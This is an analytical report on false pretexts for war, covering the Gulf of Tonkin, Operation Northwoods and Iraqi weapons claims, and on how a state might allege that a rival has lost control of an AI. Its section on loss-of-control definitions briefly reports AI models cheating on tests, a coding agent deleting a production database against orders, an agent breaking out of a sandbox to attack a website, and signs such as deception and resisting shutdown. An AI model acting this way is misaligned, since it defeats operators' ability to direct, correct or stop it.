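# False security claims as grounds for war, and how a state might invent an AI emergency

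## What counts as a pretext, and what is loss of control of an AI?

A pretext for war is a stated reason for an attack that hides the real reason, or one that officials found after they had decided to attack. Governments have also gone to war on claims that they believed but that turned out to be wrong, and outsiders often cannot tell the two apart. In August 1964 the US Congress authorised President Lyndon Johnson to use force in Vietnam after reports of two attacks on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which never took place. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over stocks of banned weapons that their search teams then failed to find. In March 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the United States of running a biological weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories.

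The next false security claim used to justify war may be about AI. Some strategists propose that states threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project when it becomes dangerous enough, and one such danger is that the rival's engineers lose control of the system. A government that wanted to attack for other reasons could allege that this had happened. In this report, the accusing state is the government that makes the allegation, and the accused state is its target.

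States give reasons for their wars partly because the law requires them to. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence if an armed attack occurs, until the UN Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The Council may also authorise force under Article 42, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoes it. These rules do not clearly allow force by a state that fears a danger but has not been attacked, and lawyers disagree about how imminent an attack must be before a state may strike first. This gives an accusing state a motive to describe a distant danger as a present one.

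### Four kinds of claim

Arguments about false grounds for war tend to confuse whether a claim was true, or believed by the people making it, with whether it influenced the decision to attack. Fabricated, inflated and mistaken claims differ in how true they are and whether the people making them believe them. A claim is a pretext if it is given as the reason for an attack but did not motivate the decision, so even a true claim can be a pretext.

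A claim is fabricated when the people making it know that the event or threat does not exist. Operation Northwoods is an unusually well documented plan for such a claim. On 13 March 1962, General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, sent the secretary of defense the chiefs' *Justification for US Military Intervention in Cuba* (1962), a list of pretexts for invading the island. The head of the covert campaign against Fidel Castro's government had asked for the list. The chiefs suggested dressing friendly Cubans in uniform to stage an attack on the American base at Guantanamo, blowing up a US ship in the bay and blaming Cuba, and mounting a terror campaign in Miami and blaming it on Cuban agents.

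In their most elaborate scheme, the planners would paint an aircraft to look exactly like a civil plane belonging to a CIA front company and fill it with passengers travelling under false names. South of Florida, this double would drop low and return to an air base. The original plane, converted into a pilotless drone, would continue over Cuba, broadcast a distress call about Cuban fighters and be blown up by radio signal. International radio stations would then tell the United States what had happened, so Washington would not have to "sell" the incident. In a companion scheme, a fighter pilot would fake his own loss near Cuba, and the rest of his flight would come home with "a true story as far as they knew". In both schemes, the chiefs planned to supply the kind of independent witnesses people usually rely on to check a suspect claim.

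The political scientist David Gibbs (2004) points out in *Pretexts and US Foreign Policy* that the government rejected the proposal and that no record shows anyone carried it out.

An inflated claim presents a real threat as larger or more certain than it is. Gibbs recalls that at the start of the Cold War, Senator Arthur Vandenberg advised President Harry Truman to "scare hell out of the American people", believing that nothing else would win their support for a conflict with the Soviet Union. The advice concerned how large to make an existing threat look, and it does not prove that Truman took it. Inflation is generally harder to establish than fabrication, because an official can leave out the doubts without saying anything false.

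A mistaken claim is a false claim that its makers believe. In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes how quickly the alarm led to military planning. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command had produced the report with a large language model, and that US forces prepared to intercept the ship by force. If they had done so, Beijing could easily have taken the error for a fabrication.

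The remaining kind of pretext is a real event that officials use to justify a decision they have already made. In February 1965 Vietcong fighters killed several Americans at Pleiku, in South Vietnam. The attack happened as reported, and President Johnson responded with a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam. Large numbers of ground troops followed later that year. McGeorge Bundy, one of Johnson's advisers, later remarked that "Pleikus are streetcars". The historian George Kahin explained that, like a streetcar, such an attack was bound to come along soon, and the administration was ready to use it.

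### Which came first, the decision or the provocation?

Gibbs identifies a pretext by the order of events. Officials decide on a policy first, and the "provocation" that legitimates it comes second. He calls the pretext orchestrated when officials manufacture the event or substantially misrepresent it, and a pretext of convenience when they wait for a suitable event, as at Pleiku. He thinks officials prefer to wait because a real event can't be exposed as fake and cause a scandal. The Northwoods plan partly supports this. Before proposing the fake airliner, its planners suggested harassing Cuba and convincing it that an invasion was imminent, in the hope of provoking a genuine Cuban reaction.

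The test is hard to apply because a pretext and a sincere response look the same from outside, with an event followed by an attack. The difference is when somebody decided to attack, and governments keep that date secret. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Northwoods* (1962) recommended that the paper itself be kept from the commanders of the main US military commands and from American officers working with NATO. A board examining records connected with the Kennedy assassination finished reviewing the 197-page file in October 1997, thirty-five years later, which is too late to help anyone deciding whether to support a war.

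People can disagree about what the records show even when they are open. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, and US military spending then tripled, along lines that officials had set out in NSC-68, a National Security Council paper. Gibbs argues that the war served as a pretext for the rearmament. He relies partly on a memoir by Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, who wrote that the paper had become national policy in April, two months before the invasion. Gibbs disputes the account of another scholar, Michael Cox, who wrote that Korea had persuaded a sceptical Truman. Yet Truman asked in April for more information on what the programme would cost, and he formally approved the paper as policy only at the end of September. Whether the decision to rearm came before the invasion depends on whether it was made when senior officials agreed on it or when the president approved it.

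Northwoods shows the risk of reading too much into a plan, since the chiefs had sketched out the war and its justification but the decision never came. There is also nothing sinister about a government resolving in advance to fight if attacked, which is how deterrence works. The order of events is therefore best treated as evidence about whether the attack would have gone ahead without the provocation. Bundy's remark suggests that it would have in the case of Pleiku, but in most cases no one outside the government will know for years.

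### What people mean by loss of control

People have lost control of an AI system when those responsible for it can no longer direct, contain or stop it. Published definitions roughly agree on this, but they differ on how serious the failure must be and whether it must be irreversible.

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be "potentially" catastrophic, this definition includes failures that have not yet hurt anyone. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a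 think tank, defines it as a system straying so far from its authorised limits that the operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo the unwanted results.

The fullest comparison comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, went through 130 works and found 40 scenarios of lost control. Only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage, and four of those 12 ended in human extinction. The reviewers found no common definition. Even two texts that large groups of experts had negotiated turned out to be at odds:

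- Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the risk is that humans lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A model that cheats to get a high score on a test arguably qualifies already. So does a coding system that wiped a production database after its user had told it to change nothing.
- Under the International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments back, one or more systems must operate outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". Neither the cheating model nor the coding system comes close. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the 2026 edition of this definition for a framework on how to respond once a system has escaped.

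A 2025 US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal defines loss of control broadly. Read literally, the definition covers any system that operates beyond the scope its designers intended or deviates from their rules, whether or not harm follows. Chinese regulators use the term for both extreme and routine risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that their safety framework of September 2024 raised the possibility that a future AI might obtain resources by itself, copy itself and compete with humans for control. Their May 2026 guidelines for AI agents list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and system vulnerabilities as a security risk for developers to manage.

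Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. They place its upper limit at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure they adapted from the US government's threshold for a national-level cyberattack on data. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction. They admit that the boundaries are inexact, but they drew them partly because they fear that a loose definition will encourage people to raise false alarms over lesser failures.

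The Institute for Security and Technology's report contains a different kind of scale, modelled on terrorism alerts and similar warning systems. It has five warning levels above a baseline of zero and tracks seven warning signs, including deception, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources without authorisation.

| Level | What observers would see |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning signs in research, testing or everyday use |
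| 1, low | Warning signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in everyday use, or several research findings pointing to the same sign |
| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more signs in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more signs in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections that do not work, harm at scale |

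Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on where the world stands today, but they report that each of the seven signs has already appeared in experiments or real use. They join many of the criteria with "and/or", so two honest analysts could put the same incident on different levels. They also mark a threshold beyond which operators cannot return a system to a safe state "without destructive measures". They meant it as a guide for monitoring, but a state that accused a rival of crossing it would already have an argument for bombing, because by definition only destructive measures could make the system safe.

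The vagueness of "loss of control" lets a state exaggerate a threat while making a claim it can defend. Suppose an AI agent at a foreign laboratory breaks out of a locked-down test and attacks another company's website, as an OpenAI model did according to AFP's *Has AI become too powerful to control?* (2026), and the staff shut it down the same afternoon. An accusing state then announces that its rival has lost control of an AI. It can defend this claim under the EU's wording, but its public, which has read about extinction, will imagine something far worse. The accused state can truthfully reply that it never lost control under the Safety Report's wording, but it will appear to be lying.

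The same looseness could help a government hide a real emergency by describing it as a failed test. Somani and colleagues found that governments share no common framework for analysing these risks, and that no clear threshold exists for when an incident should set off an emergency response.

### Has any state attacked on such a claim?

As far as public reporting up to October 2026 shows, no state has attacked another on a claim that it had lost control of an AI. States have started to attack data centres, but for more familiar reasons. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* covers the main cases. In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. In October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to the Russian internet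 company Yandex, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Both sets of strikes came during wars that were already under way.

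## How did a doubtful naval report lead to war in Vietnam?

On 5 August 1964 American aircraft openly bombed North Vietnam for the first time, in response to a reported second attack in the Gulf of Tonkin that never happened. Officials readily believed the false report because North Vietnamese boats had attacked an American destroyer on 2 August.

### The clash of 2 August

Two American operations were under way off the North Vietnamese coast that summer. In OPLAN 34A, South Vietnamese commandos in fast patrol boats raided coastal targets under plans that the US Department of Defense had drawn up. In the Desoto patrols, US destroyers sailed along the coast, each with a van of radio-interception equipment lashed to the deck. Separate offices ran the two operations, but the patrols gathered intelligence that the raiders could use, and the two operations could easily look like a single campaign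 from the shore.

*Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds, and the Flying Fish*, Robert Hanyok's study for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, traces the trouble to the night of 30 July. Commandos attacked the island of Hon Me that night while the destroyer Maddox was patrolling the same stretch of coast. On the morning of 2 August the NSA warned American commands in the region that the raids had put North Vietnam on guard and that it might react severely to the patrol. The agency did not send the warning to the Maddox, but the ship learned what was coming from other stations' intercepts.

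Three torpedo boats attacked that afternoon. The Maddox fired first, with three warning rounds, although the Johnson administration always insisted that the North Vietnamese had. The torpedoes missed, jets from the carrier Ticonderoga damaged the boats, and the destroyer was left with one bullet hole. Intercepted messages suggested that naval headquarters in Haiphong had tried to call off the attack.

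Johnson decided not to retaliate. He sent Hanoi a protest note and added a second destroyer, the Turner Joy. On 3 August he announced that the ships had orders to destroy any force that attacked them in international waters. The raids went on, and around midnight local time, commandos shelled a radar station at Vinh Son.

### 4 August in Washington

The Gulf of Tonkin was eleven hours ahead of Washington, so a night action there took place during the capital's working day. The times below are in Washington time.

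At 7:15 a.m. a US Marine listening post at Phu Bai, in South Vietnam, warned that North Vietnamese boats might be planning an operation against the destroyers that night. According to Levinson's *Chronology of Events* (1964), an official account from later that month, the warning reached the Pentagon at 8:13. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, called Johnson about it at 9:12. From 9:25 McNamara and his staff discussed retaliation and reviewed folders of targets in North Vietnam as further reports came in.

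The destroyers opened fire at about 10:40. Over the next two hours they reported more than twenty torpedoes and at least two enemy boats sunk. The Turner Joy fired some 300 rounds at radar contacts that appeared from every direction and then vanished. Most of the reported torpedoes were the noise of the ships' own propellers bouncing off their rudders in tight turns. Commander James Stockdale flew low over the scene for more than ninety minutes. The U.S. Naval Institute quotes him as later saying that he had "the best seat in the house" and that there were no boats there.

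Johnson had lunch with his advisers from about 1:04 to 2:50, and they agreed on a swift air strike. At 1:27, during the lunch, Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the Maddox, sent a highest-priority message. He wrote that, on review, many of the reported contacts and torpedoes "appear doubtful". Freak weather and "overeager sonarmen" might account for them, and nobody on the Maddox had seen a boat. He suggested a "complete evaluation before any further action taken".

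The message took at least an hour and a half to reach the Pentagon's command centre. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded US forces in the Pacific, had already passed on the gist by telephone at 1:59. Nine minutes later he gave his own view that a torpedo attack had certainly happened and that only the number of torpedoes was in question. Herrick partly withdrew his doubts at 2:48, reporting that he was certain the original ambush was genuine, though what followed gave "a confusing picture".

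McNamara asked about the doubts but set a deadline for the answer. At 4:08 he asked Sharp whether there might have been no attack at all. Sharp allowed "a slight possibility" and recommended holding the strike order until they had a definite indication. McNamara replied that preparations should go ahead because the launch was due at 7:00, which left an hour to spare even if confirmation took another two hours. He also worried about publicity, since he did not want to announce the attack without announcing a response, or to announce the response before it had begun.

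At 4:47 McNamara met the Joint Chiefs of Staff to settle whether the attack had happened. By the times in the *Chronology of Events*, the strike order left the Pentagon two minutes later. Staff sent it again at 5:19 with the highest priority, which is the time historians usually give for it. The meeting relied on five points:

- The Turner Joy had come under automatic fire while a searchlight lit it up.
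- Someone on one of the destroyers had seen the cockpit lights of a boat.
- An intercept showed a North Vietnamese vessel shooting at two American aircraft.
- An intercept showed North Vietnam announcing that it had "sacrificed" two boats.
- Admiral Sharp had concluded that there was an attack.

The two intercepts were a single NSA translation, issued at 3:33 that afternoon. Sharp also relied on it for his conclusion. When he called at 5:23 to say he no longer had any doubt, he cited the sacrificed boats and said the message "pins it down better than anything so far". So three of the five points depended wholly or partly on this one translation.

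Sharp's headquarters kept the carriers on hold until 7:50, and confusion between two time zones delayed them another hour. The first aircraft took off at 10:43. Johnson spoke on television at 11:36, and the first bombs fell at 1:15 a.m., sixteen hours after McNamara's first call. The launch was nearly four hours late, which was enough time for a linguist to recheck the translation.

### What the intercepts showed

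A second look would have revealed serious problems. A US Navy station at San Miguel, in the Philippines, had intercepted the message and translated the key phrase as "we sacrificed two comrades", but the NSA's version had "ships" instead of "comrades". San Miguel had also reported two separate messages, intercepted four minutes apart, which the NSA joined into one.

Hanyok concludes that the first message probably concerned the fighting of 2 August, when the North Vietnamese had lost men and believed they had damaged an aircraft. The second described what observers had seen on the night of 4 August, when they apparently mistook American flares for falling planes. The North Vietnamese had logged the first message for transmission barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire that night. Because it had to be drafted, enciphered and relayed by hand, somebody must have written it at about the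 time the shooting began, too early to report the outcome. The NSA's translation omitted both the logging time and the time of interception. Officials received it in mid-afternoon, after the battle, and read it as North Vietnam's account of that battle.

The morning's warning was also doubtful. The intercepted text named no target, and the Vietnamese phrase that the Marines translated as "military operations" can also mean a long march or, for a boat, a voyage. San Miguel read the same message as an instruction about refuelling. At 10:40, just as the destroyers opened fire, Phu Bai reported that two torpedo boats, including one it had named that morning as part of the attacking force, were about to be towed home for repairs. The NSA suggested in response that boats from another base, Quang Khe, had carried out the attack, but the patrol boats known to be stationed there carried no torpedoes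 and could not have covered the distance in time.

American listening stations had also heard no sign of a battle. On 2 August they had intercepted North Vietnamese tracking reports, orders and chatter between boats. On the night of 4 August they picked up no attack orders and no radar signals from attacking boats, and the last accurate position Haiphong had sent out for the destroyers was hours old.

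Hardly any of this appeared in the official version. The NSA supported its account of a second attack with 15 reports, but Hanyok found 122 relevant ones in its files. He estimated that the agency left nearly 90 percent of the available intelligence out of the summaries it issued after the attack and a final chronology in October. For the chronology, it used six of the 59 reports bearing on 4 August, and all six could be taken as signs of aggression. In a summary of 6 August, the agency claimed that the intercepts proved the attack "irrefutably". It cited as one proof the sentence "Khoai had met the enemy". Khoai was probably the commander of the torpedo-boat squadron. The original message, sent hours after the supposed battle, was an instruction to a boat about what to do *when* it met the enemy.

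In Hanyok's account, the NSA's staff believed the Navy's report and made the intercepts fit it. He does not think this was a conspiracy, and he found no manufactured evidence and no collusion at all levels, so the U.S. Naval Institute goes too far when it says he found that some signals were falsified. Fewer than ten people staffed the watch centre, working shifts of twelve to sixteen hours, and some of the linguists were barely a year or two out of language school. The staff were unsure whether the crucial message referred to that night's events, and decided by what Hanyok calls an analytic "coin toss". Fatigue cannot explain a chronology published in October, however, and he describes the later summaries as "deliberately skewed". He found no document ordering this, and he rejects the idea that the administration pressed analysts for the answer it wanted. On this evidence, the claim was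 mistaken on 4 August, and the agency then inflated it in its reports by presenting thin evidence as proof.

### The rebuttal from inside the agency

The study appeared in a classified journal in 2001 but became public only in late 2005. The National Security Archive's *Tonkin Gulf Intelligence "Skewed" According to Official History and Intercepts* (2005) credits press coverage with overcoming resistance from senior officials, who had reportedly feared comparisons with Iraq. That December, Louis Giles, the National Security Agency's director of policy and records, wrote a rebuttal to the study, *The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005).

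Giles accepted that there had been no attack and was persuaded that the agency had joined two messages. He denied that anyone had skewed or withheld intelligence. He argued that the Marines at Phu Bai had made a prudent assumption, because most commanders would rather have a false warning than none. The October chronology was an internal history with a handful of readers. The agency had sent its reporting to the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and other customers, and the president himself had heard about the uncertainty over "comrades". Giles quoted an NSA manager who remembered officials asking for all the intercepts to do their own analysis: "They weren't overly interested in what we thought." He also cited McNamara's 1968 Senate testimony that the intercepts were "not the deciding factor" in the decision to strike.

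Hanyok (2006), in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"*, checked the transcript and found that Senator Stuart Symington had spoken those words and McNamara had only agreed. Hanyok also cited an August 1964 memorandum proposing a joint post-mortem by the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, which suggests that the chronology was more than an internal history. Johnson's experts had told him that the phrase about comrades could mean either two boats or two men. Hanyok replied that the Vietnamese words for these are quite distinct, so the experts were wrong. The original Vietnamese text would have settled the question, but it is missing. Giles attributed the loss to routine destruction of raw material, while Hanyok answered that the missing papers were numbered reports, which the NSA had kept in other cases.

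Some of Hanyok's own evidence supports Giles's argument. The NSA did not ask its stations for every intercept until after the bombing, and many of the translations date from two to four days after the crisis, so nobody could have withheld those translations from McNamara on the afternoon of 4 August. But Phu Bai had issued its report about the tow by 10:40 a.m. and San Miguel its refuelling version by 2:38 p.m., and neither was among the five points. The charge of selective reporting therefore fits the summaries from 5 August onwards better than the reporting in the hours before the strike, when the main problem was speed.

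Ray Cline, then a deputy director of the CIA, remembered that everybody was demanding the intercepts and "didn't want anybody to take any time to analyze it". The historian Edwin Moise (2005), in *Tonkin Gulf and the WMD Issue*, thinks this is how the error reached policymakers. They were judging raw intelligence, which they are not well qualified to do, before specialists had tested it. The manager's remark in Giles's rebuttal describes the same thing, though he offered it in the agency's defence.

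### What Congress knew when it voted

The resolution that authorised Johnson to use force was first drafted before the incident. William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, had prepared a draft in June, but Johnson put it aside because he feared it would spoil his moderate image before the November election. The version that Congress received let him take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and "all necessary steps, including the use of armed force" to help states covered by the Southeast Asian defence treaty. Congress began debating it on 6 August and passed it the next day, the House without a dissenting vote and the Senate by 88 to 2.

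On the evening of 4 August, McNamara publicly called the attacks "unprovoked" in a statement that the Naval History and Heritage Command reproduces. When Senator Wayne Morse asked on 6 August about the raids on the coast, McNamara replied that the Navy had "played absolutely no part in" any such South Vietnamese operations and had not known of them, and he left open whether there had been any. Yet on 3 August he had told Johnson privately that there was "no question" the raids had a bearing on the first attack. John McCone, the director of the CIA, had told the National Security Council on 4 August that the North Vietnamese were reacting defensively to attacks on their islands. Another raiding party was heading up the coast while the destroyers were firing at their radar contacts. Officials in Washington never mentioned this raid, and McNamara left it out of classified testimony four years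 later.

Members of Congress also did not know how the president might use his new powers. Moise writes that some who disliked the idea of a major American war voted for the resolution because they saw little danger of one. The administration had spent months planning a much larger American role and had kept those plans hidden. Johnson sounded sincere about wanting to avoid a big war because he did want to avoid one, but he concealed that he had found no alternative he could accept.

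The evidence for the attack was still missing while Congress deliberated. On 6 August, a day and a half after the first bombs, the Joint Chiefs sent an urgent message to naval commanders in the Pacific asking for "proof and evidence of second attack" that would "convince United Nations Organization". The United States needed this proof because it had already bombed, and its claim of self-defence rested on this attack. The same afternoon, a Defense Intelligence Agency representative told the NSA that McNamara had found its latest summary "insufficient for his purposes". That night the NSA asked the interception team on the Maddox for any proof of the attack. The team replied within five hours that it had none, and Congress voted later that day, 7 August.

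Commanders collected some plausible-looking material, but senior officials did not want to present it in public, where people might examine it. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee reopened the case in 1968, McNamara called the signals intelligence "unimpeachable". The committee received the contents of the NSA's October chronology, but not the reports that the chronology had left out. Many senators still remained sceptical. McNamara defended the claim of a second attack for decades and, according to HistoryNet, first wrote in 1999 that there had been none.

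In a press release of June 1970, Senator Robert Dole described the Gulf of Tonkin resolution as the peg on which the escalation had hung, and proposed repealing it. The Senate approved his amendment by 81 votes to 10, according to HISTORY.com's *Senate votes to repeal Gulf of Tonkin resolution* (2009). The repeal became law on 12 January 1971, in section 12 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-672* (1971), but the war continued.

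### What a day's delay would have changed

General Bruce Palmer, the Army's deputy chief of staff for military operations, later said he had realised within twenty-four hours that the attack had probably not happened, and that most of his counterparts in the other services agreed. Cline soon had doubts, as did Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau. The head of the NSA division that covered North Vietnam seems to have been sceptical from the morning of 5 August. Moise is reasonably confident that two senior advisers warned Johnson within a week, though no document records it. Johnson came to believe the doubters and told a colleague that the sailors had been "shooting at flying fish".

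Some of these recollections date from long afterwards, when few people wanted to admit they had been fooled. Even so, Moise's conclusion is persuasive. Johnson was willing to hear that nothing had happened, but he was determined to make his announcement on 4 August, which left no time for anyone to tell him. North Vietnam's boats posed no danger that required bombing by morning. The reasons for the hurry were politics and publicity. Johnson was campaigning against Barry Goldwater, a noted hawk, and McNamara was anxious to announce the attack and the response together.

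More time alone would not have been enough, though. Naval commands in the Pacific reviewed the incident within weeks and concluded that the attack had happened, and a Defense Department team that interviewed the crews found strong evidence for it. Cline recalled that his analysts knew they were getting bad information from the fleet but had orders to give only the facts, without discussing how good the evidence was. A longer inquiry by the same people, who were reluctant to contradict the Navy or the president, might have gathered more documents but reached the same conclusion.

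A similar incident six weeks later suggests what a pause could do. On 18 September two other destroyers in the Gulf fired almost 300 rounds at radar contacts and claimed up to five sinkings. Washington began planning another strike, but this time the Joint Chiefs ordered a search for debris the next morning. The searchers found no wreckage or oil slick, and Johnson ordered no retaliation. The comparison is imperfect, because by then Johnson had his resolution and good reason to distrust such reports. But Herrick had suggested the same kind of daylight search on 4 August, and the strike order went out before dawn in the Gulf.

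Waiting a day would probably have prevented the bombing of 5 August. It is much less likely to have kept the United States out of the war, because the plans and the draft resolution already existed and the attack at Pleiku came six months later. But the administration would have had to ask Congress for the resolution based on the clash of 2 August alone, and senators would have had more reason to press McNamara about the raids that led up to that clash.

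## How did the claim of Iraqi weapons survive inspection and dissent?

In the Gulf of Tonkin crisis, officials in Washington acted before specialists could check the report, but specialists had months to check the claims about Iraqi weapons. Government scientists objected in writing and international inspectors visited the suspected sites, yet the United States and Britain invaded in March 2003 to remove weapons that did not exist.

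### Why suspicion was reasonable

Saddam Hussein's government had used chemical weapons against Iranian troops and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, and American intelligence had underestimated its nuclear and biological weapons programs. In November 1990 analysts judged that Iraq would probably not have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War of 1991 they learned that it had been much closer than almost anyone expected. They had also thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres and arming 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with it.

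Iraq made that admission only in 1995, when UN inspectors confronted it with evidence of suspicious imports and when Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who had run the weapons programmes, defected. Until then, Iraqi officials had hidden documents and blocked searches. The inspectors left at the end of 1998. In Moise's reconstruction, Washington reasoned that Saddam must have had something worth hiding, because he had endured years of economic sanctions rather than cooperate, and that he would surely rebuild his programmes once nobody was watching.

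This was a sensible inference about motives, but the agencies had little else. They had depended on the inspectors for information, and after 1998 they had no human source inside Iraq reporting on the weapons, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). In December 2000 the agencies still saw no sign that Iraq had taken major steps to revive its nuclear programme. The fullest account of what went wrong after that is the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report by a presidential panel led by former senator Charles Robb and Judge Laurence Silberman. The *Case Study* faults analysts for letting their suspicion of Iraq harden until they were demanding evidence that it did *not* have weapons, rather than for having the suspicion at all.

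### Three weeks in September

In September 2002, with a vote on war approaching, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons. These estimates formally set out the joint judgment of American intelligence agencies and record their disagreements. By 12 September, George Tenet, the director of central intelligence, had ordered one. The drafters borrowed language from existing papers, circulated a text on the 23rd, held one day-long meeting on the 25th and printed the result on 1 October. They skipped peer review and the panel of outside experts, and a senior official later said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

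The agencies stated in the estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade if nobody stopped it. In earlier papers they had written only that Iraq could have biological weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the agencies had overstated most of the estimate's main judgments or lacked the evidence for them.

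It found that some of the agencies' confidence came from basing one guess on another without carrying over the doubts about each earlier guess. The agencies wrote that Iraq had restarted production of chemical weapons and might hold as much as 500 tonnes of agent. They inferred this largely from signs that Iraq had moved such weapons in the spring of 2002. They inferred the movements largely from the presence of a particular tanker truck, which they took as a possible sign of chemical or biological activity.

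Colin Powell, the secretary of state, presented the case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. He and his staff had spent days at CIA headquarters trying to remove anything doubtful, and he assured the Council that solid sources backed every statement. His speech still included two of the three best-known claims, about aluminium tubes and mobile laboratories, while the president made the third, about African uranium, in a speech of his own.

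### The aluminium tubes

According to The New York Times, US intelligence agencies learned in early 2001 that Iraq planned to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminium tubes from Hong Kong. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which employs the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were casings for an 81-millimetre artillery rocket. They had exactly the same dimensions and alloy as the tubes Iraq had used in that rocket and declared to inspectors in 1996.

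The Energy Department accepted that the tubes could be used in a centrifuge, but said it would be a bad one. Its laboratory calculated that Iraq would need 10,000 to 14,000 of these centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Energy Department. The CIA drew confidence from specialists at the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, who called the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket.

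The CIA could have settled much of this with little effort. Iraq had copied its rocket from the Italian Medusa, and a CIA officer suggested getting the Medusa's specifications. The agency refused in early September 2002, saying it already knew the tubes were for centrifuges. It also tested the tubes without inviting the Energy Department. One of its analysts explained to Senate staff that "we were trying to prove some things that we wanted to prove". When contractors reported in January 2003 that the tubes seemed too weak, the CIA challenged their methods and received a "correction".

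The October estimate included the doubters' objections, so policymakers could read them. But the objections lost force because the Energy Department, which rejected the tubes as evidence, still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme, partly on the basis of the reports about African uranium. Its representative later conceded that the department "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting". This left only the State Department's bureau dissenting from the main nuclear judgment.

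Powell told the Security Council that experts disagreed about the tubes, which was more candid than much of the public case for war. He said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, and argued that their tolerances were too fine for rockets. He did not mention that his own department's intelligence bureau was among the doubters. The Energy Department had already pointed out that the tolerances were less fine than those Iraq had used in its earlier centrifuges, and that inexperienced engineers copying a foreign design often specify more precision than they need.

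After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for the weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes Iraq had tried to import. This did not explain why Iraq wanted finer specifications when it had been accepting cruder, Iraqi-made tubes for the same rockets. The investigators attributed the specifications largely to engineers who feared their demanding chief and tightened the figures to look effective.

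### Curveball's mobile laboratories

Nearly all the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball who had sought asylum in Germany. He told German intelligence officers that Iraq was making germ agents in vehicles to hide them from inspectors. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, but they passed his statements to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports based on them between January 2000 and September 2001. The agency's officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and left analysts to judge whether he was truthful. The analysts trusted him because his account was detailed, technically plausible and close to what they already believed.

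There were plenty of warnings about Curveball. An American official who met him in May 2000 noticed that he was badly hung over and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In 2001, two foreign services noted that satellite pictures showed a wall across the route he said the trailers used to enter and leave one site. American analysts set this aside and speculated that the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled Curveball told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, and added that the service would deny saying so.

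Most of these doubts stayed in internal CIA messages that other agencies' analysts could not see. The October estimate credited the claim to several sources, but the other three had supplied only one report each. In May 2002, the Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice that one of them, a defector introduced by an Iraqi exile group, was a fabricator. But it had not withdrawn his report, and analysts were using it again by July.

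On 19 December 2002, an officer from the CIA division that dealt with the Germans told a meeting that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the agency should not rely on him. A weapons analyst insisted that he was reliable. The official who had called the meeting deferred to the analyst. The next day, he began his summary of the meeting with the reasons for trusting Curveball and noted near the end that the Germans might be losing faith in their source.

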